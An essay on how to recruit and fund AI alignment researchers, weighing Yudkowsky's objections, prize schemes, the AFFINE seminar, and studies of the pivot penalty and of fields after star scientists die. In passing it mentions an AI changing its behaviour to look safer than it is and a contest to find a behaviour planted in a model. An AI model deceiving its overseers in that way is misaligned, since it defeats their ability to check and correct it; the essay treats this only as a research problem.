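Yudkowsky's last reason is that the geniuses will not know where the real difficulties lie, so they cannot tell good work from bad. The funders cannot either, unless he checks everything for them, and he says he lacks the stamina. Although most outsiders learn, he doubts that reading is enough. To him, a core alignment researcher is someone who could have written his list without prompting.

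Few of his peers accepted that test. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects responses to each point on the list from eight of Google DeepMind's alignment researchers. Most of them thought people could make progress without having come up with all the arguments themselves, and one said every existing research field is a counterexample to the idea that they can't. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the list mostly collected points others had already made. He wrote that his own organisation's report on eliciting latent knowledge described at least ten difficulties just as serious, about half of which overlapped with Yudkowsky's. So other people could produce such lists with different priorities, and using the test to choose researchers would mostly select those who share Yudkowsky's priorities.

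The DeepMind researchers had less to say about hiring geniuses. The only comment on that point was "Not sure (what have we tried?)".

Yudkowsky concedes that very talented people have better odds than a random stranger, especially if they are in their twenties, interested in the problem and well read on it. He doesn't say why age matters. A funder can judge interest and reading in an hour's conversation, but not from a list of prizes. Beating a random stranger is a low bar, though, so the concession gives little support to advocates of newcomers.

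### Paying after the work is done

Yudkowsky would put somewhat more hope, though not much, in promising large sums to anyone who produces good work, paid only after the work is done. The funder can then judge finished work instead of predicting what a person will do, as awarding a grant requires. Credentials don't matter under this arrangement because a student and a Nobel laureate can submit work on the same terms.

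Prizes still require somebody to recognise good work, and Yudkowsky has just argued that the field can't. Suppose 100 people submit something and only one submission is good. A judge who accepts good work 80% of the time and mistakes bad work for good 5% of the time will reward, on average, 0.8 good submissions and about five bad ones, so six prizes in seven go to bad work. If the judge is fooled only 0.5% of the time, most prizes go to good work. Grants are subject to the same errors, since somebody has to decide whether to renew them, and also to errors of prediction. Prizes are therefore still more accurate than grants, but they aren't worth much unless the judge is very hard to fool.

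If nobody could tell good work from bad, no way of recruiting would work, including prizes. Yudkowsky avoids this conclusion because he thinks a few people can tell, himself among them. If so, the main limit is those people's time, which they could spend judging applicants' short trial projects as well as finished work. Christiano argues that in almost every field, checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He was writing about whether people could check AI systems' proposals, but the point applies at least as well to proposals from other people. If he is right, funders can hire based on trial work, and Yudkowsky's argument supports only the narrower claim that they shouldn't hire on reputation alone, which is hard to dispute.

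Prizes also have the practical drawback of paying nothing until the work is done. Unless someone lends money against a future prize, the scheme would favour people with secure jobs over the talented twenty-somethings in Yudkowsky's concession.

Others have suggested ways around the lack of a judge. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, decided to rely on his own taste and hire research assistants with his own money, and he would like people who became wealthy at AI companies to do the same. The person who pays for the work then also judges it. But few researchers can afford this, and those who can have the money because of earlier success at AI companies, so past achievement still determines who does the choosing. Their assistants will also tend to work on ideas their employers already like.

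In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) observes that a problem leaders and policymakers can't grasp is probably also hard for researchers and funders to see, and so gets neglected. Dai concludes that making such a problem clear is almost as valuable as solving it. Funders can judge this kind of work because they know whether they understand a problem better than they did before, though a clear account of a problem that doesn't exist can still mislead them.

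### Why researchers end up on easy problems

Yudkowsky blames the state of the field on the people who enter it. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. He imagines two graduates on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, learns why it is hard, realises she is making no progress and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge who is right. After a few months he has small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying him. Wentworth argues that, over many such careers, most of the field ends up working on problems that are easy to make progress on.

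Wentworth admits that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones. The story can explain why researchers cluster where they do, but it can't show that they are in the wrong place. Christiano, who disagrees with Yudkowsky about much else, also thinks people gravitate to whatever is most tractable.

Wentworth's remedy differs sharply from Yudkowsky's. Wentworth wants to recruit people with about the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, because physicists often see how to approach the hard problems when others don't. He doubts that anything can replace years of technical study. Although he criticizes the field's habits, his position is close to that of people who want to bring in scientists from other fields, except that he looks for skill rather than fame. He has only an undergraduate degree himself and says that ability and knowledge matter, not credentials.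 A funder who can't judge these as well as he can will probably rely on credentials instead.

Wentworth's evidence is also thin. It includes attendees of ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, who had mostly chosen that kind of work before he met them. One reviewer later wrote that his essay was wrong about the technical background of researchers at the training programme MATS, and that recruiting smarter people was hardly an insight. Another liked the diagnosis but thought that researchers with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the central problem.

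### A month without deliverables

In 2026 a group called AFFINE tried to change the incentives for newcomers to AI alignment. AFFINE argues that funders and colleagues reward work whose value is easy to see, and that most training programmes require such work within months. In an unsettled field, it says, the only reliable way to deliver that fast is to accept someone else's framing of the problem too early and do ordinary research within it, so newcomers who might have done foundational work settle for more accessible, less important problems. AFFINE counts anyone new to alignment as a newcomer, including researchers who move from other fields.

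AFFINE responded with a seminar in a château at Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, from 28 April to 28 May. Its funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), budgeted $179,520 for about 35 people. That is roughly $5,100 each, a sixth of what Anthropic spends on a fellow in a month. Applicants needed no knowledge of AI safety, but they did need strong technical skills, and the examples included mathematicians, founders and researchers from other fields. AFFINE still looked at achievements, but it wanted fresh approaches from the people it chose, which was unusual. Refine, an earlier programme that sought new research agendas from outsiders, had wanted the same. Unlike most programmes, AFFINE told funders in advance that it expected no promising research by the end.

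Thirty people took part. Mentors, including Ngo and the theorist Abram Demski, gave talks and advice, but good mentors are scarce, and AFFINE also thought that relying on them discourages initiative. Participants did much of the teaching. In an app built for the seminar, they marked the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers scheduled talks and workshops on four days a week and left two for participants to run their own sessions.

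The hardest part was persuading people that nobody would grade them. The organisers report that participants didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant says that halfway through, the organisers called a compulsory meeting to tell people they were putting far too much effort into presentable output. The organisers think they finally succeeded by saying outright that they wanted ambitious theory, nothing empirical, and nothing that anyone could get far with in a month.

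Two explanations fit this episode. The proposal had offered year-long grants to about ten of the most promising participants, so they had some reason to suspect a hidden contest. But researchers may also avoid hard problems when nobody is pressing them for results. Johannes C. Mayer, who commented on the proposal and later served as a mentor, had tried to teach alignment research and found that students turned instead to a tractable side question or to studying linear algebra, where the path was clear. Wentworth describes the same tendency. If it is common, removing deadlines will not be enough to get researchers to work on hard problems.

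A month after the seminar, participants rated it on ten-point scales, giving it 9.1 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. On average they were still in touch with 7.3 other participants. These answers are good evidence that people valued the seminar and made lasting contacts, which matters in a field where many work alone. They can't show that anyone's understanding improved, because a participant who had absorbed a mistaken theory would also have rated it highly. There was no comparison group, and one month is too early to judge a long-term effect.

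AFFINE's organisers admit that they can't measure whether they achieved their main aim, which was to free people to think without worrying about output. They point to the number of whiteboards that participants filled. Because they didn't demand results, they lack the usual evidence that a programme works, so anyone asked to fund the second seminar, planned for January, must rely mostly on the judgment of the organisers and mentors. It would help to follow the thirty participants for several years, alongside applicants whom AFFINE narrowly turned down, though somebody would still have to judge the work of both groups.

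### Testing alignment on real models

Yudkowsky published his list when researchers had much weaker models to study. Much alignment work is now experimental, and a researcher can often find out within days whether a technique makes a model more honest on a given test. This feedback is close to the quick correction that the geniuses Yudkowsky describes are used to.

Christiano made this objection in 2022. He agreed that people must get alignment right the first time they run a system able to overpower them, but argued that they can learn useful things before then by building and studying small-scale examples of alignment failures.

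Yudkowsky's answer, in point 13, was that many of the worst problems will not appear naturally in weak systems, such as an AI changing its behaviour to look safer than it is. Researchers could provoke such problems early, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work on much stronger systems. Christiano replied that researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that solving it would let them study the rest. Researchers on the DeepMind team disagreed with one another. One expected useful demonstrations of the problems, while another thought that some would show up early and many others only later.

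Whether to recruit people by past achievement depends on the work. Someone with a strong record in machine learning has shown the skills needed for experiments on current models, and a funder can check the results, so Yudkowsky's objection to hiring on achievement is much weaker for that work. The objection still applies to judging whether those results will hold for far more capable systems, because nobody gets quick feedback on that. As results from current models become easier to get, the field will fund more Bobs and fewer Alices. Christiano, who shares part of this worry, wrote that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

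## Does expertise carry over to a new field?

Recruiting scientists into a new field for their past achievements assumes that their skill will carry over. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin, Benjamin Jones (who proposed the burden-of-knowledge argument) and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on tens of millions of papers. They found a pivot penalty, meaning that papers do worse the further their authors move from their earlier work. In open contests, though, people working outside their own field have done slightly better than specialists. Alignment resembles each of these settings in some ways.

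### Measuring a change of direction

Hill and colleagues measure pivot size, or how far a scientist's new paper moves from their recent work, by comparing the journals cited. They count how often the new paper cites each journal, then do the same for everything the scientist published in the previous three years. Pivot size is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts. It is 0 if the scientist cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the lists have no journal in common.

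Suppose a chemist's recent papers cite journal A three times and journal B once, and the chemist's new paper cites A once and journal C three times. Multiplying the old and new counts for each journal and adding the products gives 3. Each set of counts has a length of √10, the square root of the sum of its squares. The cosine similarity is 3 divided by the product of the two lengths, or 3/10, and the pivot is one minus that, or 0.7. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues average the authors' pivots.

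Three scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 illustrate the pivot scores. One had studied a related coronavirus in Ethiopian camels and then worked on isolating the new virus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from influenza and HIV to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third had modelled urban crime and then wrote about forecasting the epidemic, a pivot of 0.95.

### What moving costs

Across 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, 7.4% of those with the smallest pivots became hit papers, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The average is 5% by definition. A scientist who switches between two of the database's 22 broad fields typically goes from a pivot of about 0.5 to one of about 0.7, which reduces the chance of a hit by roughly 40%.

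Papers with small pivots are also three to seven times as likely as those with large pivots to be among the most cited, whether that means the top 10% or the top 0.1%. The penalty for large pivots appears in 93.5% of the 153 narrower fields that Hill and colleagues could test, and in most fields it has grown over time.

Some of the gap exists because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who don't. Hill and colleagues checked this using papers from 2005 to 2010 whose authors had published several times in the same journal. The table gives the estimated fall in the hit rate as pivot size goes from 0 to 1.

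| Papers compared | Fall in hit rate |
|---|---|
| All papers in the sample | 7.5 points |
| One person's papers | 4.1 points |
| One person's papers in journals of the same field | 4.3 points |
| One person's papers in the same journal | 3.1 points |

Nearly half of the overall gap comes from differences between researchers who pivot and those who don't. The other 4.1 points are still a large loss, since only one paper in twenty becomes a hit.

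### Scientists whom events pushed or pulled

Even comparing one person's papers can mislead, because scientists choose when to change direction and may do so when their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied people whose plans had been upset by somebody else's mistake. They followed about 165,000 scientists who had cited one of 13,455 papers before it was retracted, leaving out the papers' own authors. They compared these scientists with about 163,000 others who had similar publication records and had cited other papers from the same journals and years.

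After a retraction, the affected scientists' average pivot grew by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Among the 18,505 who had cited the retracted paper more than once, the pivot grew by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 points.

The retraction results are good evidence that losing a line of work hurts, but a poor guide to how much harm pivoting itself does. If all the harm came from pivoting, going from 0 to 1 would mean a loss of 16 to 19 percentage points, about four times the estimate from comparing one person's papers. Forced moves may be worse than chosen ones, but a retraction can also ruin half-finished projects and discredit work that never changed direction. A smaller test, on 843 researchers who had relied on psychology findings that later failed to replicate, implies a loss of 112 points, which is impossible for a percentage. That estimate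 is very imprecise, but an inflated figure is also what one would expect if failed replications do damage in other ways.

COVID-19 drew scientists to a new subject. Papers from 2020 had not had time to gather citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often papers in the same journal had become hits over the previous twenty years. COVID-19 papers as a whole still showed the penalty, but it appeared in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some fields had only a few dozen COVID-19 papers, so chance explains part of the difference. Still, experience may count for less when a subject is new to nearly everyone.

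### Seniority and new colleagues

Career stage makes little difference to the penalty. Among papers from 2010, it is 6.4 points at the start of a career and grows by about 0.1 points a year. Hill and colleagues call this growth small, but over twenty years it adds about two points, a third of the starting figure. Comparisons within each person's own papers point the other way, with a penalty of 5.0 points for authors one to three years into their careers and 3.1 points for those with ten years or more. These estimates are too uncertain to tell the groups apart, so they give a funder no reason to think that professors adapt better or worse than postdocs.

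Finding the right colleagues may not be enough to fill the gaps in a scientist's knowledge of a new field. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and their authors worked with new co-authors unusually often. Larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact, but within every kind of team the hit rate fell as pivots grew. This is a rough test, because a scientist moving into alignment needs a co-author who already knows alignment, and the test only separates teams by how many new co-authors they had.

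### Where the penalty comes from

When scientists move far from their earlier work, their papers tend to cite pairs of journals that other papers rarely cite together, so the work is novel for science as well as for them. These papers also contain fewer of the usual pairings. Earlier research found that the most cited papers generally contain mostly conventional pairings and a few unusual ones, which suggests that scientists who make large moves have plenty of ideas but too little grounding in established work.

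The data only weakly support this explanation. Among papers of middling conventionality, the penalty fell from 10.1 to 9.8 points when Hill and colleagues adjusted for novelty and conventionality. The pattern of journals people cite when they pivot therefore explains little of the penalty.

Readers may also be biased against researchers from other fields. Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'* (2025), an opinion piece by a scientist, presents the study as evidence of a bias against researchers who leave their established field. The scientist had helped to study how the pandemic changed the US prison population, and recalls a colleague who praised the resulting paper but wondered what it had to do with the scientist's expertise.

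Comparing a scientist's papers within a single journal partly tests whether bias explains the penalty. Those papers pass the same editors and reach much the same readers, and the penalty among them is about a quarter smaller than across all of that scientist's papers. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research*, a study of how journals and reviewers judge papers that cross disciplines, found only modest effects, some of them favourable. That study is only partly relevant, because a paper can cross disciplines without its author having changed fields. Together, the results suggest that bias explains a minority of the penalty and that most of it comes from knowing less about the new field.

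### What the measure misses

The Unjournal, which organises public reviews of research, asked one evaluator to assess the working-paper version of Hill and colleagues' study (summarised in Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the findings, but thought that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The evaluator also wondered whether slow rewards or changing editorial tastes at journals could explain the pattern, and questioned the use of journals to define a change of direction.

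In the *Nature* version, the penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition probably doesn't explain it, at least within a decade. It also remains when they classify references by field. Publication rates show a penalty too. Of 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all those with the smallest pivots were formally published within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest were. The 2.2% hit rate covers only published papers, so it probably overstates how often large pivots succeed.

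The benefits of pivoting are harder to measure with such data. Citation counts include citations to the paper a physicist writes on entering biology, but they don't capture what biologists later do with the physicist's methods.

Counting journals can also exaggerate how far a researcher has moved. The crime modeller with a pivot of 0.95 had already published on sequences of events that trigger one another and on how viruses spread through networks, work that is close to the mathematics of epidemics. A game theorist who began working on problems like Stuart Russell's off-switch game would score almost as high while using familiar tools.

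The measure is also flawed in computing, because it counts each year's conference proceedings as a new journal. Researchers who stay on one topic but cite the latest conference papers therefore appear to be changing topics. Of the ten fields in which Hill and colleagues found no penalty, the three largest are small computing fields, and they attribute the missing penalty there to the proceedings. Larger computing fields show the usual decline. The proceedings problem matters for alignment because the field's formal papers mostly go to machine-learning conferences.

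For recruiting, the biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who move to a new field and stay. Hill and colleagues measure pivot size against only the previous three years of an author's work, so a physicist's first alignment paper counts as a large pivot, while their tenth, four years later, may count as a small one. The main results therefore describe the first few papers after a move. The penalty remained when Hill and colleagues compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work, but their results give little evidence of how quickly people who switch fields recover.

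The study also left out anyone with fewer than five papers, because the comparison required a publication record. It therefore compares converts with researchers who stayed in their field. That helps a scientist who is thinking of moving, but a funder choosing between a convert and a newcomer needs to know which does better work in the new field. The study doesn't show whether a convert's 2.2% is better or worse than what a newcomer achieves with a first paper.

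### Changing subject before a research career

Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied people who changed subject at the start of a doctorate, using 171,347 applications to one large American research university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's last degree was in a different subject from the programme.

The average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a typical 15%, after adjusting for grades, test scores and other background. Among students who enrolled, those who had changed subject graduated more slowly, with a 10.7% lower rate of finishing at any given time. Their publication and citation counts did not differ reliably from other students', either on average or among the top performers.

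Xiang and colleagues caution that they can't show that changing subject caused the delays. Their data came from a single university, and admissions committees had already picked the most promising applicants. If the pattern is general, a physics graduate who begins a career in alignment should expect a slower start than a computer science graduate, and no better work.

In the main analysis, having a referee who had published in the target field appeared to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty. That estimate was statistically uncertain, but analyses using two other measures of the change of subject supported it. A letter from such a referee may help because it shows that the applicant has already done something in the new subject.

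### Contests that outsiders win

*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) reports that distance from a problem could help people solve it. The study covered 166 problems that 26 firms had posted on InnoCentive, a website where companies offer cash prizes for solving research problems. Most of the firms' laboratories had tried and failed to solve them, in some cases for years. As many as 80,000 scientists could see the problems, 993 submitted solutions, and the firms declared 49 problems solved.

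Jeppesen and Lakhani asked the people who had submitted solutions to rate each problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after adjusting for time spent and for who chose to enter.

This result is less dramatic than its reputation suggests. Only 39 winners answered the survey, and the 3.3% is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Entrants rated their distance from the problem at 2.9 on average, where 4 meant the edge of their field, so the typical entrant felt fairly close to the problem. About 65% had doctorates. People who saw no way to approach a problem never entered, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that too great a distance would hurt a solver's chances.

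The winners' methods suggest that expertise did carry over. Almost three-quarters of the winners had built on solutions that they or others had already developed. A protein crystallographer explained a puzzling toxicology result with techniques routine in crystallography. For another problem, which called for a food-safe way to deliver a polymer, the four winners included an aerospace physicist and the owner of a small farming business, each with a different approach. These people didn't need to learn a new field, because a company had written up a problem from it that they could solve with their existing skills.

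Contests also benefit from large numbers in a way that hiring doesn't, because the company pays only for the solution that works. Suppose an outsider is less likely than a specialist to solve a problem, as the pivot penalty would suggest, with a 2% chance rather than 5%. If everyone works independently, twenty specialists will produce at least one solution 64% of the time, while a hundred outsiders will do so 87% of the time.

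That advantage depends on being able to recognise the solution, because without a clear test, inviting many outsiders mainly adds bad entries that look good. InnoCentive's staff helped each firm write two or three pages on how it would judge the entries, and the firm's scientists then assessed the entries without knowing who had sent them. Jeppesen and Lakhani consider such criteria indispensable. Their historical example is the prize that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for finding longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, believed that only astronomy could provide the answer. But the law defined success as accuracy within a set fraction of a degree, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually met the need with a better clock.

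### A convert's first years in alignment

Some alignment problems are already suited to open contests. For example, a laboratory could plant a hidden behaviour in a model and offer a cash prize for finding it, and a statistician or neuroscientist might win with a technique that nobody in AI uses. A contest would be little help in finding a training method that keeps a far more capable system honest, because nobody can yet write an equally clear test for that.

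The pivot penalty probably varies within alignment too. A chemist who takes up experiments on current models will compete with many skilled people and should expect the full penalty. On the unsettled questions, established researchers have less of a head start, so the penalty may be smaller. The uneven results from COVID-19 research fit that guess, though virologists agreed more on their basic concepts than alignment researchers do.

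Funders can reduce the penalty for switching fields by looking for people whose tools fit a particular problem, even if they have published in journals that seem remote from the field. They can also wait longer before judging converts, whose output after six months is a poor guide to the next ten years. Anthropic's residency falls entirely within the period when the penalty applies, and even Yoshua Bengio needed over three years to produce a formal safety argument. To find out whether converts or newcomers do better, funders would have to compare those who entered at the same time, several years after they entered.

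For scientists who change fields, how the people already there receive them may matter as much as skill. Doctoral applicants seem to benefit when someone in the new subject vouches for them, and Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders do unusually well in fields that have just lost a leading scientist.

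## Do leading scientists keep outsiders away?

Outsiders may do well after a leading scientist dies because that scientist's presence had kept them away, or because the people who enter then are unusually good. If the first explanation is right, recruiting famous scientists to a field could discourage later newcomers. The best evidence comes from Azoulay and colleagues, who treated deaths as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some fields but not others.

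### What happened after 452 deaths

The economists started from 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession. Scientists qualified through research funding, citations, patents, membership of a national academy or early-career honours. Of this group, 452 died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still publishing or winning grants. On average, each had published 138 papers and received $16.6 million from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues call them stars.

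The economists defined each star's subfields using the "related articles" tool in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index. The tool scores two papers as similar if they share words in their titles and abstracts, or subject keywords chosen by the library's indexers, and it gives rare terms more weight than common ones. For every paper from a star's last five years on which the star was last author, usually the supervisor's position, the economists treated the related papers as one subfield. They did not use citations or co-authorship to define subfields because they wanted to measure how both changed.

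Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers. For one, about how budding yeast forms spores, the tool returned 72 related papers, eight of them by at least one of his collaborators. The 452 stars produced 3,076 subfields, which had an average of 76 papers each by the time the star died. These subfields are much smaller than what most people mean by a field.

Azoulay and colleagues compared the dead stars' subfields with 31,142 subfields whose stars were still alive. Each comparison subfield started from a paper in the same journal and year as a dead star's paper, with similar citations, a similar number of authors and a star of similar age. Publishing declined in both groups after the death, partly because the tool picks out topics near their peak, but it declined more slowly where the star had died. A "rise" in these results therefore means a rise relative to the matched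 subfields. For example, if a subfield went from 10 papers a year to 8 while its matches went from 10 to 7.4, that would count as a rise of 8%.

On this measure, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7% and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. (The model is exponential, so a coefficient of 0.082 means a change of e^0.082 − 1, or 8.6%.) Collaborators had written only about 11% of each subfield's papers, so the total rose by about 5%, though that estimate is imprecise. The 8.6% is the average gap over all the years after a death; Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* (2019) wrongly gives it as a yearly growth rate. The gap widened with time, and there was no sign of it before the death.

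Most of the additional papers were good, at least as measured by citations. The table shows how papers by people who had never worked with the star ranked against all papers from the same year.

| Citation rank | Average papers per subfield before the death | Change after any death | Change after a sudden death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 6.7 | −3% | −10% |
| Second quarter | 13.4 | +1% | −7% |
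| Third quarter | 20.0 | +3% | −4% |
| Top 25% to top 5% | 21.3 | +13% | +9% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | 5.1 | +26% | +28% |
| Top 1% | 1.3 | +38% | +36% |

Sudden deaths are a cleaner test because a scientist who expects to die can prepare successors. After the 185 sudden deaths, the total output of researchers outside the star's circle rose by only 2.6%, which could easily be chance, but their output of highly cited papers rose as much as in the full sample. The safest conclusion is that these outsiders produced more highly cited papers after a star died, though it is doubtful that they produced more papers overall.

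The 38% rise is also small in absolute terms, at about half a paper, because the average subfield had only 1.3 papers in the top 1%. Still, applying the percentages for all deaths to the number of papers in each row suggests that about a third of the net additional papers were hits, compared with less than a tenth of papers before the death.

The estimated size of the overall effect depends on the method. Azoulay and colleagues found a 28% rise when they combined all of a star's subfields into one, and a 5% rise when they matched each subfield with a single comparison. They could not distinguish the 5% rise from zero.

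### Who wrote the new papers

The growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the star's subfield. Azoulay and colleagues had expected the star's rivals within the subfield to take over, but there was no growth among scientists who had written more than about 6% of their papers in the star's subfields.

Few of these outsiders were newcomers. Only 1.24% of the papers in the subfields were by scientists publishing for the first time. Their output rose by about 8% after a death, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. The growth came mainly from scientists with established records in other subfields, which favours recruiting such converts over newcomers.

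The 1.24% figure probably undercounts newcomers, however. The economists could identify only American medical-school faculty and people with NIH grants, so they missed students who later left academia. They also classified each paper by whichever identified author had the most experience in the subfield, so a doctoral student's first paper, written with a professor, counts as the professor's. The results are good evidence about who led the new work, but students may have done much of it.

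Outsiders brought ideas from elsewhere to questions already central to the subfield. Using the tool's similarity ranking, Azoulay and colleagues found a 12% rise in papers closest to the star's own and no rise in those further away. The growth came from papers that cited nothing from within the subfield, and the new work drew on more recent research.

The outsiders did not overturn the subfield. The rise in their papers did not appear among those that scored highest for disruption, although that score has the flaws Larrègue and Gingras identified. Azoulay told Undark that nobody knows whether the outsiders were opposing the star's views, but he thought they were probably doing what Kuhn called normal science. The results therefore show how a subfield with settled standards renews itself, and are weaker evidence about how a field without such standards finds its first paradigm.

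It is also unclear how much science gained overall. Azoulay and colleagues found no change in the total output of the non-collaborators they followed, and argue from this that the entrants gave up work in other subfields. But they followed only people who had published in one of the star's subfields before the death, and most of the growth came from people who arrived afterwards.

### Why outsiders had stayed away

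Stars using their power over money and journals to block rivals can't explain much of why outsiders stayed away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and only three edited journals. Leaving these stars out hardly changes the results.

Azoulay and colleagues think a star's presence is enough to discourage outsiders. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 18% after the deaths of stars with above-median NIH funding, compared with 1% after the deaths of other stars. When they divided stars by citations instead, the increases were 13% for the more cited stars and 4% for the less cited.

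Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, suggested to Undark that this might happen because scientists have more ideas than time, so they consider whether an idea is so controversial that getting anyone to accept it would take a lot of effort. The physicist Aaron Clauset added that many people in a field have a stake in a star scientist's ideas, so the star doesn't have to do anything to hold back competing ones.

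The additional papers published after star scientists died included many hits, which suggests that the stars had discouraged people with strong ideas as well as weak ones. One possible reason is that the people with the most to contribute also have the best alternatives, and would rather take a good idea to a subfield where they expect a friendlier reception.

Azoulay and colleagues then examined which other features of a subfield might keep outsiders away, using only the subfields of the more highly cited stars. The table shows how much the number of papers by non-collaborators rose after a star's death in subfields that scored low or high on each feature.

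| Feature of the subfield | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Papers closely resemble one another | +22% | +7% |
| Papers mostly cite others in the subfield | +17% | +10% |
| Researchers co-author in tight groups | +14% | +7% |
| Star's collaborators wrote many editorials | +16% | +9% |
| Star's collaborators sat on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
| Star's collaborators held much of the subfield's NIH money | +19% | +9% |

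In all six comparisons, entry was weaker where the subfield was close-knit or the star's collaborators controlled resources. But Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out chance for the first three differences, and describe the others as "not always statistically significant". The pattern also does not hold among less-cited stars. In their subfields, entry rose by 16% where collaborators sat on NIH panels and not at all where they didn't. The economists warn that such comparisons show only correlations, since close-knit subfields may differ from others in many ways.

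The evidence for deterrence is indirect because nobody interviewed the outsiders. Some may not have known that the star had died. Journal editors may also have accepted more papers from other people once they stopped receiving them from the star's group, in which case the change came from the journals.

The evidence gives little support to Planck's picture of elderly scientists holding back the young. Almost all the growth followed the deaths of stars aged 60 or younger. Perhaps older stars no longer dominated their subfields, or their successors had already taken over. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) likewise argues that the position and influence of established scientists often matter more than age alone.

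### What a star's collaborators lose

A field that lost its leading scientists to make room for outsiders would also lose the support those scientists give their collaborators. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) measured this loss by following 5,267 co-authors of 112 stars who died suddenly. The co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% relative to that of similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. The fall became clear three or four years after the death, and output did not recover.

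The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas. Those who worked on the same topics as the star were hurt most, while those who had only appeared with the star in the middle of long author lists were unaffected. The effect was larger when the star was highly cited, but not when the star was especially well funded. Former students did not suffer more than other co-authors, though they might have if the star had mainly been finding them money and jobs. The effect was strongest for co-authors early in their careers and disappeared for those with more than 25 years' experience.

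Newcomers may benefit from leading scientists in the same way. *Birth of prominent scientists* reports that researchers who start out with a highly productive co-author publish about 27% more papers a year. Leading scientists can choose the most promising students, which probably explains part of that gap.

The ideas that spread from stars may also be less varied. *Don't follow the leader* (2023) reports that the researchers most inspired by a star receive more citations but, as a group, add little novelty. A funder who brings a famous scientist from another field into a young one can therefore expect more productive collaborators and newcomers, but some independent work may never start.

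### How this fits with the pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues found that papers do worse the further their authors move from their earlier work, yet Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders wrote hit papers. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the meaning of "outsider". Someone who had spent a career on yeast cell division would count as an outsider to a 72-paper subfield on yeast spores, but would still cite many of the same journals, so Hill and colleagues would record a small pivot.

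The outsiders were also a select group. The pivot penalty describes the average move, including moves by people whose previous project had collapsed. People who entered after a star's death chose a particular topic, and many probably brought a method or an idea that suited it. Their papers used outside sources to address central questions, a combination similar to the mix of conventional and unusual material that earlier research found in highly cited papers. Some may also be habitual movers, who stay innovative throughout their careers according to *The Longevity of Innovation*.

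Undark reports that the outsiders' new papers were cited more than their earlier work. If so, they benefited from moving instead of facing the usual penalty. But the citation ranks in the table above compare their papers with everyone else's from the same year, so they cannot show whether a given person did better by moving.

The two studies also measure different things. Hill and colleagues estimate the chance that a paper becomes a hit, while Azoulay and colleagues count the hits in a subfield. More attempts can produce more hits even if each attempt is less likely to succeed. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because more attempts should also have produced more weak papers, and they did not.

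The results support recruiting converts whose tools fit a particular problem, and suggest choosing a problem the field already considers central.

### Who would be a star in alignment

Azoulay and colleagues measured stars' standing across science by their publications, citations and grants, and their importance within a subfield by the share of its papers they had written, about 15% on average. Alignment's best-known figures would score very differently on these two measures. Bengio has an enormous number of citations but has written only a tiny share of the field's papers. Yudkowsky and Christiano have shaped the field's questions for much longer, partly through forum posts and reports that neither measure would count.

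No one is likely to dominate the whole field by the second measure. Co-authoring 15% of the 954 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 would have meant writing more than 140. In a research agenda with 76 papers, it would take about 11. So if alignment has stars in this sense, they probably lead individual agendas, and any deterrent effect would fall on outsiders with a rival approach to the same question.

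There are reasons to expect that effect to be weaker in alignment than in biomedicine. Outsiders can publish without the approval of alignment's incumbents, and most of those 954 papers apparently appeared without it. Alignment is also growing fast, and in biomedicine, subfields that had been especially active before the star's death saw only half as much additional entry as quieter ones, perhaps because outsiders had already been arriving.

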